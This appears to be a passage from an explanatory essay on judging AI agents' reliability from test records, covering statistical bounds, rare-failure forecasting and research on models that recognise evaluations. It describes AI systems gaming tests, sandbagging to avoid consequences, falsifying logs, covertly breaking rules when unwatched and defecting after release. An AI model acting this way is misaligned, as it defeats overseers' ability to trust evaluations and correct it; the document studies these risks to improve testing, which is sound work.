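If the tasks and grading stay fixed and there are enough trials, a record can show that outcomes changed, roughly when, and for which users. It rarely shows the cause, because several things usually change at once. For example, two of the 2025 faults began within about a day of each other. MarginLab always installs the newest release of Claude Code, so a change in its pass rate could come from the model or the product.

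More detailed logs narrow the possible explanations but still leave more than one. The blog rentierdigital.xyz describes how Stella Laurenzo, who runs AI infrastructure at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January to early April 2026. The median length of the model's reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March, and the number of files it read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. The lower effort setting is an obvious possible cause of part of this. But Anthropic had also changed how the product displayed reasoning, which may have affected the logs, and her team's tasks may not have been equally hard in both months.

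Anthropic identified the causes by removing single lines from the system prompt and comparing the scores, building small examples that reproduced the token fault, and withdrawing suspect changes. But its engineers never reproduced the token fault on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change there as a precaution, so it remains unclear whether that model was affected.

A customer can't undo a vendor's change, but she can help locate its source by running the same tasks through two routes. In spring 2026, she could have compared Claude Code with her own fixed agent that called the model through the API. Her agent's pass rate would have held steady while Claude Code's fell, which would have pointed to the product as the cause. In August 2025, comparing Anthropic's own service with Google's would have pointed to the servers. With 1,500 trials on each route, she could detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage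 points. This method would not reveal a change to the model itself, because that would affect both routes equally.

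## Forecasting failures that the record does not contain

Comparing pass rates only helps with failures that have already happened. Suppose the refund agent has handled 800 requests without a failure, and the manager's main worry is a rare and serious one, such as paying a claim into a stranger's account. She has no past failures from which to calculate an average or a trend, but she still has to judge how likely that failure is.

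### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails independently on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence the manager can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 800 requests the bound is 0.37%, six times the 0.06% that Jeffreys smoothing gives as a best guess. An agent with a failure rate at that bound would have a 78% chance of at least one failure in next month's 400 requests. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the manager would need 300,000 clean requests, or about 58 years at 100 a week.

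The bound is too low if failures tend to cluster. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats a model's repeated replies as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions can correlate them. If the 800 requests came in 80 batches of ten similar claims, and the claims in each batch always succeeded or failed together, the manager would have only 80 independent trials and a bound of about 3.7%.

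Researchers in software reliability have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can wait for an aircraft's control software to fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

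t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again before it fails. Critical aircraft systems may have a target of one failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But testing alone could justify a median life of a billion hours only after a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

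Finding and fixing faults improves reliability slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and each repair helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

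### How one update limits the forecast

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Suppose the refund agent has a clean record of ten million requests, which gives a bound of 3 in 10 million, and the vendor then updates the model. If there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a fault that makes the agent fail on 1 request in 1,000, the forecast for the next request is at least

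0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

This is more than thirty times the old bound. A record ten times as long would not lower it, because all the trials would still be of the old system.

Clean trials after the update do lower it. After m of them, the chance that the fault exists is

0.01 × 0.999^m / (0.01 × 0.999^m + 0.99)

The probability that the fault is present falls to 0.37% after 1,000 clean requests and to 0.1% after about 2,300, when the fault adds only 1 in a million to the forecast. But the manager has no reason to be sure that a fault would cause exactly 1 failure in 1,000. If it caused 1 in 10,000, she would learn little from 2,300 clean requests about whether it was there. The fault that adds most to the forecast after m clean requests has a failure rate of 1/(m + 1), because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would cause fewer failures. She needs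 about 3,700 clean requests to bring the fault's contribution below 1 in a million whatever its failure rate.

The manager also needs evidence for the 1%. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a good product in all n uses. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, they estimate the chance that it will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the manager applies this to the vendor's updates, she needs 98 good updates in a row before she can put the chance that the next one is bad at 1%. After five, the chance is 1 in 7. The estimate also assumes that the next update is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

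The risk also accumulates with frequent updates. If the vendor updates the model every week and each update has a 1% chance of introducing such a fault, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 41%. A bug fix carries the same risk as any other update. Littlewood and Strigini say that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

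### Replacing a system with a supposedly better one

A vendor will usually say that an update is an improvement, and the manager may partly believe this. To use that belief in a standard Bayesian analysis, she would have to give a probability for every possible failure rate of both versions. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the worst forecast consistent with them. The worst-case failure rate of 1/(m + 1) is a simple example of this approach.

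*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a new system that an assessor thinks is at least as good as the old one. In one example, she is 99% sure the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure the new system is no worse than the old. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case forecast is an 11% failure rate. The table below shows how tests without failures lower this forecast, in failures per 100,000 demands. In the last two columns, she also believes the old system may be perfect, meaning it never fails.

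| Clean tests of the new system | No belief in perfection | 50% sure the old system is perfect | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 513 | 470 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 36 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.61 |

If the assessor gives no probability to the new system being perfect, her forecast never falls below 1 failure in 1,000 demands, however many tests the system passes. In the worst case, the old system fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 and the new system is exactly as good. Such a system would pass 10,000 tests in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. But the assessor's stated beliefs don't require her to give any probability to a better system, so the passed tests can't shift probability toward one. If she gives some probability to perfection, each passed test raises it.

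An assessor might reasonably believe that a simple shutdown program is perfect. That belief is harder to defend for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and may have a small chance of failing on almost any request. A complete probability distribution for the old system's failure rate can also lower the limit. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case forecast is 3.9 per 100,000, and it can eventually fall to 1 per 100,000.

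Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1 demand in 100. If the new system has the same two possibilities, 1,000 tests without a failure almost rule out the bad one, and the forecast falls to about 0.4 failures per million demands. Now suppose the new system is better, so that the bad possibility is only 1 failure in 1,000 demands. A system that bad still passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the forecast after the tests is about 270 failures per million demands, roughly 600 times higher. The improved system has the lower forecast before the tests, but the tests are less likely to reveal a fault if it has one.

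*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) later extended the approach to tests that may depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. The assessor's beliefs remain the weak point. Littlewood and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily, and they knew of no real case where anyone had quantified the belief that a new system is no worse.

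### Extending a line through the near-failures

A record of successes and failures leaves out how close each success came to failing. Two prompts can both get a safe reply, even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a dangerous reply and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. Deployment simulation cannot do this because it counts only the failures in its sample.

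Their method works as follows:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecaster can sample many replies or, for a fixed reply, calculate p from the probabilities of its tokens.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as the prompt comes closer to causing a failure.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores has an estimated survival S of i/(m + 1), which is the share of all prompts that would score higher.
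4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line is reasonable because extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

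Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and the fitted line has a = −8.0 and b = −27.9. One prompt in 100 then has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in a million chance. If the developer sampled one reply to each prompt, they would almost certainly see no failures. Extending the line gives the forecasts below.

| Prompts in use | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
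|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 10 million | 1 in 79 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

The developer can also forecast the chance that at least one reply fails. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

### How accurate the extended line was

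For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of another 10,000 to 90,000 would be, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply.

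The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports only a more favourable figure of 86%, which comes from using 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

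The line did better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model. The line was also better at forecasting the chance of at least one harmful reply in up to 500,000 requests.

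A second test used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. For each question, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase the model's own power, under any system prompt. The average error was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the bell curve. The line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, when no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

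Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, since this only requires extending the line somewhat further, but checking would require generating billions of prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. The method therefore accounts for a larger number of prompts, but not for users who change what they ask or a vendor who changes the model.

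The developer may be able to avoid part of this problem by continuing to measure scores after release. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line to live traffic and using it to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This could give an early warning, but it would be expensive without token probabilities. A hundred replies to a prompt will rarely include a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, so a customer like the refund manager could measure only her riskiest prompts.

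### Why the line is usually too high but sometimes far too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into parts with different causes. One part comes from how the method estimates rarity, and its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale. The method assumes that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is about 1.8 times rarer than assumed, while the tenth highest is only about 1.05 times rarer. The ten highest scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, and extending the line through them usually gives a forecast that is too high.

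This agrees with the tests by Jones and colleagues, in which about two thirds of the forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on this overestimate as a safety margin. Its size depends on the numbers of prompts and on the model's scores, and other errors can outweigh it. For example, if scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, the forecast may be too low.

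The most dangerous error occurs when the test prompts lack a rare kind of input. Suppose one refund request in 5,000 includes a forged bank letter, and the agent is much more likely to fail on these requests than on any others. A test of 500 requests has a 90% chance of containing no forged letters, but 100,000 requests in use would contain about 20. If the test contains none, the developer would fit the line to near-failures on ordinary requests, so extending it would forecast only the worst ordinary request. Changing the formula can't solve this if the agent's scores on ordinary requests are weak evidence of how it handles forgeries.

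The same reasoning applies when inputs change after the test. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have very different worst cases. Their construction needs only about two unusual inputs, however large the deployment is. If two forged letters appeared among 100,000 requests, a drift alarm based on the overall mix of requests would not detect them.

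They also found forecasts that were too low on real prompts. Using WildChat conversations that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 for a small Qwen model. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets in that experiment had larger underestimates.

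The prompts may explain the difference from the earlier results. Jones and colleagues used one standing instruction to generate all the requests about a given substance, so each set was probably quite uniform. Real conversations vary more, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of conversation.

### Training a model to have forecastable failures

If a better formula can't predict the missing failures, a developer can try to change the model so that the existing formula works. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small set representing the evaluation and a large set representing deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it. This training requires deployment-scale data, but the developer can then forecast for new sets of prompts from small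 samples.

Training a model only for forecast accuracy can make it more dangerous, because the training can correct a forecast that is too low by making the model's ordinary replies riskier. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

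With this safeguard, the squared error for passwords the model had not seen in training fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which is meant only to lower the risk, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the forecast hardly matters after either one.

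In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. There, the method did not clearly beat ordinary training, which simply teaches the agent to do its task well. The forecasts' squared error fell by a factor of 14 with the method and 15 with ordinary training. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts for the errors they had seen in training, the factors were 52 with the method and 26 with ordinary training.

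A gentler version is meant to keep the model's risk scores near their original levels, so it better tests whether training can improve a forecast without removing the danger. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so typical errors roughly halved. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 WildChat sets held out of training. Squeezing the highest scores closer together makes any forecast look better, so the researchers also checked how much of the improvement came from this. After a rough correction, the gentler version still improved the forecasts by a factor of more than 3 in both settings, whereas the main version made them worse in both.

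These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores depended on a single token. Training covered only changes in inputs that the researchers could sample beforehand. When they tested on the mildest attacks and deployed on harsher ones, training on that same split still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but this improvement may not hold for an unexpected type of attack.

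A model could also lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. By the 3/n rule, zero leaks in 8,064 replies is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, and the result would be much weaker evidence for a model that avoids failing during tests.

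## Why a strategic system's record can mislead

A run of passed tests is good evidence only if a system that fails in use would also fail the tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A regulator could have repeated the test a thousand times without learning what the cars emitted on the road. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that advanced AI systems could come to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone programming them to.

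The argument requires only that the system behave as if it reasoned strategically, not that it be conscious or have desires. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an experiment with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to remove the fast replicators, so they measured replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

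### How gaming differs from drift

When drift makes an accurate record out of date, the manager can correct her forecast with new trials. But if the agent is gaming its tests, the record misrepresents its performance in use from the start, and new tests of the same kind repeat the error. Using a shorter window or fitting a curve doesn't help either, because the agent passes every test. It may have one constant failure rate in tests and another in use.

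Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes the problem as one of identification. The choice of test affects the system's behaviour, which violates the usual statistical assumption that a process doesn't depend on how it is measured. If a system can respond to signs of a test, passing shows only that it belongs to a set of possible systems that all behave well under that test but may behave very differently elsewhere. A model's behaviour may also depend on features of its tests because the model is fragile rather than strategic, and Santos-Grueiro notes that test results can't distinguish between these causes.

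The manager can avoid this problem by grading real refunds. If the agent fails on 20% of them, she has about a 99% chance of seeing a failure in the first 20. But by then the harm has begun, and grading them doesn't help if the agent also behaves well in ordinary use and fails only when a rare opportunity comes.

### What a hundred clean trials show

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is strategic. A strategic agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails on 20% of requests. A non-strategic agent never fails. If a strategic agent recognises a share r of tests, its chance of a clean result on any one trial is

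q = 1 − 0.2(1 − r)

and after n clean trials the chance that the agent is strategic is

0.1qⁿ / (0.1qⁿ + 0.9)

| Tests recognised | Chance it is strategic after 100 clean trials | After 1,000 | Clean trials needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |
| 99% | 8.3% | 1.5% | About 1,200 |
| 95% | 3.9% | 1 in 200,000 | About 240 |
| None | Below 1 in a billion | Below 1 in a billion | 11 |

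Only tests that the agent doesn't recognise provide evidence of how it will behave in use. If it recognises 95% of tests, 100 trials include about five that it doesn't. If it recognises every test, a million clean trials still leave a 10% chance that it will fail on one real request in five. The 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 3 in a million, because the rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in tests and in use.

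The 3.9% also depends on the agent recognising or missing each test independently. Suppose instead that all the tests share a format, and that a strategic agent has a 95% chance of recognising all of them and a 5% chance of recognising none. A hundred clean trials then lower the 10% only to about 9.5%. More tests in that format can't lower it further, so the manager would learn more from a different kind of test.

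### A game between an evaluator and an AI

In the Bayesian example, the strategic agent's behaviour is fixed in advance, but Kovařík and colleagues let the AI choose its behaviour in response to the testing policy. Their game has two players, an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it has aims the evaluator would reject. Only the AI knows whether it is misaligned. The evaluator tests one copy, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to release the AI. If she does, another copy acts in the real world. Both players get 0 if she doesn't release the AI. After release, the evaluator gets 1 if the AI complies and −1 if it defects, while a misaligned AI gets 1 for defecting.

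The result depends on whether a copy can distinguish tests from use. If it can't, and has no memory of earlier tests, it must follow the same rule in both.

In a longer version, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and then plans to use it 10,000 times. Defecting means writing code with a security flaw. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and releases it only if no test reveals a flaw. If a misaligned assistant defected on a fixed 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

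A strategic assistant instead chooses its own defection rate, p. If it can't tell tests from use, it maximises its chance of passing times its payoff after release:

(1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000

Here u is the value to the assistant of complying on a real task, on a scale where defecting is worth 1 and staying unreleased is worth 0. The best rate is

p = 1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1,000/1,001)

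or zero if this is negative. Kovařík and colleagues work out the case u = 0. The table adds two nearby values and the case of an assistant that recognises every test.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell, u = 0.01 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Can't tell, u = 0 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
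| Can't tell, u = −0.01 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

The first two assistants have identical test records, but one writes 10,000 flawed programs and the other none. The company learns nothing from testing the first. Testing deters the second from defecting, because defecting risks its release and it would rather do honest work than stay unreleased, but the company still can't tell whether it is misaligned. The assistant in the last row slightly prefers staying unreleased to doing only honest work, so it takes more risks and the tests almost always reveal it. At u = 0, the tests partly deter the assistant and sometimes reveal it. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 in that case would cut the expected flaws from ten to one, but a misaligned assistant would still pass 37% of the time.

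A small change in u therefore determines whether tests deter misbehavior or reveal it, and no evaluator can measure u directly. If the AI gets some benefit from honest work, a few tests may be enough to deter it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving after release and 1 for behaving well. By the formula above, nine tests that it can't distinguish from use would make it behave well every time. The paper also considers agents with several kinds of task. Such an agent might never misbehave on one kind because it hopes to misbehave on another, so a perfect record on small refunds may be weak evidence of how it will handle large ones.

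Deterring bad behavior makes it harder for an evaluator to learn what the AI is like. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a worker on probation. A bad worker can imitate a good one by making an effort. If the test is strong enough to make imitation worthwhile, the employer learns nothing from good results, so an informative test must be weak enough that a bad worker keeps shirking. An employer who can't commit to future tests weakens them as probation continues, while one who can commit keeps them constant, even when she is nearly certain about the worker.

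### Partial recognition and memory

An AI may be able to tell only some of the time whether it is being tested or used. Kovařík and colleagues show that whether tests can catch a misaligned AI then depends on where the revealing signs appear. If the signs are common in use and never appear in tests, the AI may do best to comply whenever it sees none, so it passes every test, however many are run. If the signs appear mainly in tests, an AI that sees none will infer that it is probably in use and may defect, so tests without signs can catch it.

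*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proves a more general result for an AI that would rather stay unreleased than do only honest work. If every sign that appears in use also sometimes appears in tests, a large enough number of tests will almost certainly expose the AI. That number can be very large. If the AI defects only when it sees a sign that appears in one test in 10,000, and then only half the time, the evaluator needs about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

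If the AI remembers its earlier tests, the evaluator can still keep it unsure whether it is still being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if she can commit to the plan in advance. A misaligned AI is certain to defect at some stage, and the plan may require her to release it at that stage. If she is free to change her mind, the tests can't improve her decision. Her estimate of the chance of misalignment stays at its starting value after every pass and jumps to 100% after a defection.

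These models mostly assume that the evaluator recognises a defection when she sees one. If she can't tell some harmful work from good work, a misaligned AI can do the harmful work in every test and pass.

### When a good reputation stops being worth keeping

The testing game has a single release decision, but an operator usually decides repeatedly whether to keep using a system. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies how repeated decisions affect behaviour, using a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals. The store earns more than 1 from each rival that stays away. If a rival enters, the store can fight a price war, which costs it 1, or give way, which costs nothing. An ordinary store has no reason to fight the last rival, since no later rival will be watching. It therefore has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first.

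The result changes if the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store is then willing to fight early rivals to protect its reputation. Suppose a rival gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. Rivals stay away until three are left. The first of those three enters, and an ordinary store fights it a third of the time. Even if the rivals initially think the chance is only 1 in 1,000, they stay away as long as more than ten are left.

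Both kinds of store behave alike in the early rounds, so the rivals can't tell from the record which kind they face. They still think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, just as the manager's estimate stays at 10% when her agent recognises every test.

The length of the record doesn't determine when an ordinary store gives way. That depends on what it still has to gain. Let a be its profit from each rival that stays away, and let ρ be how much it values the next round relative to this one. In a long series, a reputation that keeps all later rivals away is worth

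aρ + aρ² + aρ³ + … = aρ/(1 − ρ)

The store loses 1 by fighting once, so the reputation is worth it only if ρ is at least 1/(a + 1). If a is 2, the store must value the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

The same reasoning applies to good conduct by a vendor or a strategic AI. Suppose the refund agent's vendor earns $1,000 a month while its record stays clean, and one dishonest act would bring in $20,000 but end the contract. Ignoring interest, the vendor earns more by staying honest if more than 20 months remain. Five clean years are therefore a good sign if the contract has three years left, but a poor one if it has only one. If the manager responds to the good record by letting the agent approve much larger refunds, one dishonest act could bring in more, and the old record becomes a worse guide.

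### What the replies have to show

These models describe systems that pursue an aim over many tasks, but current language models may have no stable long-run aims. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers deference to researchers as another explanation for why language models respond to signs of a test, though it doesn't rule out hidden aims. If that explanation is right, we can learn little about these systems from the reputation model, because a system without lasting aims has no reason to wait for the best moment to defect.

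Even a system without long-run aims could have a misleading test record, because the Bayesian example requires only that behaviour differs between tests and use, as it did in Volkswagen's cars. Anyone who relies on the absence of such aims must therefore also show that this difference is small, or that the system behaves worse in tests than in use. Knowing that a system recognises a test isn't enough to determine whether it will behave better or worse there. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), one model complied with requests more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of capability than when it treated them as tests of safety.

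A more direct reply is that systems don't recognise every test. This reply is serious, because if a system recognises 95% of tests, about 240 independent clean trials are enough to reduce a 10% suspicion to 1%. A system that can't always tell tests from real requests may also behave well in use, in case it is being tested. But the evaluator has to show that the unrecognised tests include the kinds of request on which the system might misbehave. She also has to remeasure the recognition rate for each new model, because a rise from 95% to 99% multiplies the number of trials needed by five.

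Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real use, as Williams and colleagues did when they replayed ChatGPT conversations. This works against a strategic system only if real use contains no revealing sign that the replays lack. The replays must also include the opportunities that would tempt such a system. A sample of ordinary refunds, for example, may contain no chance to steal a large sum. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether realistic tests will become easier or harder to build, since more capable AI can help both create and recognise them.

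Some researchers would wait for stronger evidence of strategic behaviour before redesigning evaluations. Kovařík and colleagues reply that such behaviour might go undetected at first and that countermeasures may take time to develop. Those who favour waiting have to show that existing tests would detect a strategic system early enough to leave time for countermeasures.

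## Measured gaming of evaluation records

The value of a clean test record depends on how often the system recognises a test. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models, but recognition alone doesn't make a record misleading. A model might correctly identify a test when asked, yet never consider whether it is being tested while it works. It might also conclude that it is being tested and behave no differently.

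A forecast goes wrong only if behaviour changes. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of the requests it takes for tests and on 5% of the others. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. Its failure rates are then

in tests: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% = 1.04%

in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%

The gap of almost 4 points is the difference in recognition rates (94 points) times the difference in failure rates (4 points). If the agent failed on 5% of requests regardless of how it classified them, both results would be 5%, even with perfect recognition.

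### How readily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional evaluations, in real ChatGPT conversations and in replays of those conversations. To measure whether the model could tell tests from real use, they gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of each run and asked which of the two it came from. A separate monitor checked the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another checked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the task is graded or overseen.

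| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the run a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

All three rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the corresponding rates in real conversations, so the detector classified at most about 14% of replays as tests.

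The detector seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It identified OpenAI's private tests as well as public ones, so familiarity with particular questions can't explain the result. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

These figures probably overstate what GPT-5.2 noticed while it was working, because the detector was given the finished run and a direct question about it. The model's own statements could understate it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a chosen pattern. Steering towards the pattern typical of tests made models say more often that they were being tested, by an amount that varied between models.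 But a model's internal signs of awareness did not necessarily match its statements, so a model that never mentions tests may still recognise them.

The replays in this comparison used GPT-5.2's own conversations. A developer testing an unreleased model has to use its predecessor's conversations, and the new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecast gives some reassurance, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it said it was in an evaluation in about 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use after release.

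### Where the reasoning comes from

In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked this reasoning through part of the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. This stage used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where reasoning length stayed about the same.

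In one test the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and in a variant it learned that a low score would. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, which gave it an incentive to underperform.

More metagaming did not always mean worse or better behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. The rest of o3's training, which included safety training, then changed two other tests in opposite directions:

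| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped stating its reasoning about oversight. A forecaster therefore can't correct a test result just by checking how often the model mentions its graders.

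### Changing the belief and measuring the behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, edited o3's reasoning so that it treated a scenario as a test or as real. The model covertly broke rules less often when it believed it was being tested and more often when it believed it wasn't. A forecast based on tests the model recognises would therefore be too optimistic, at least for the situations in the study.

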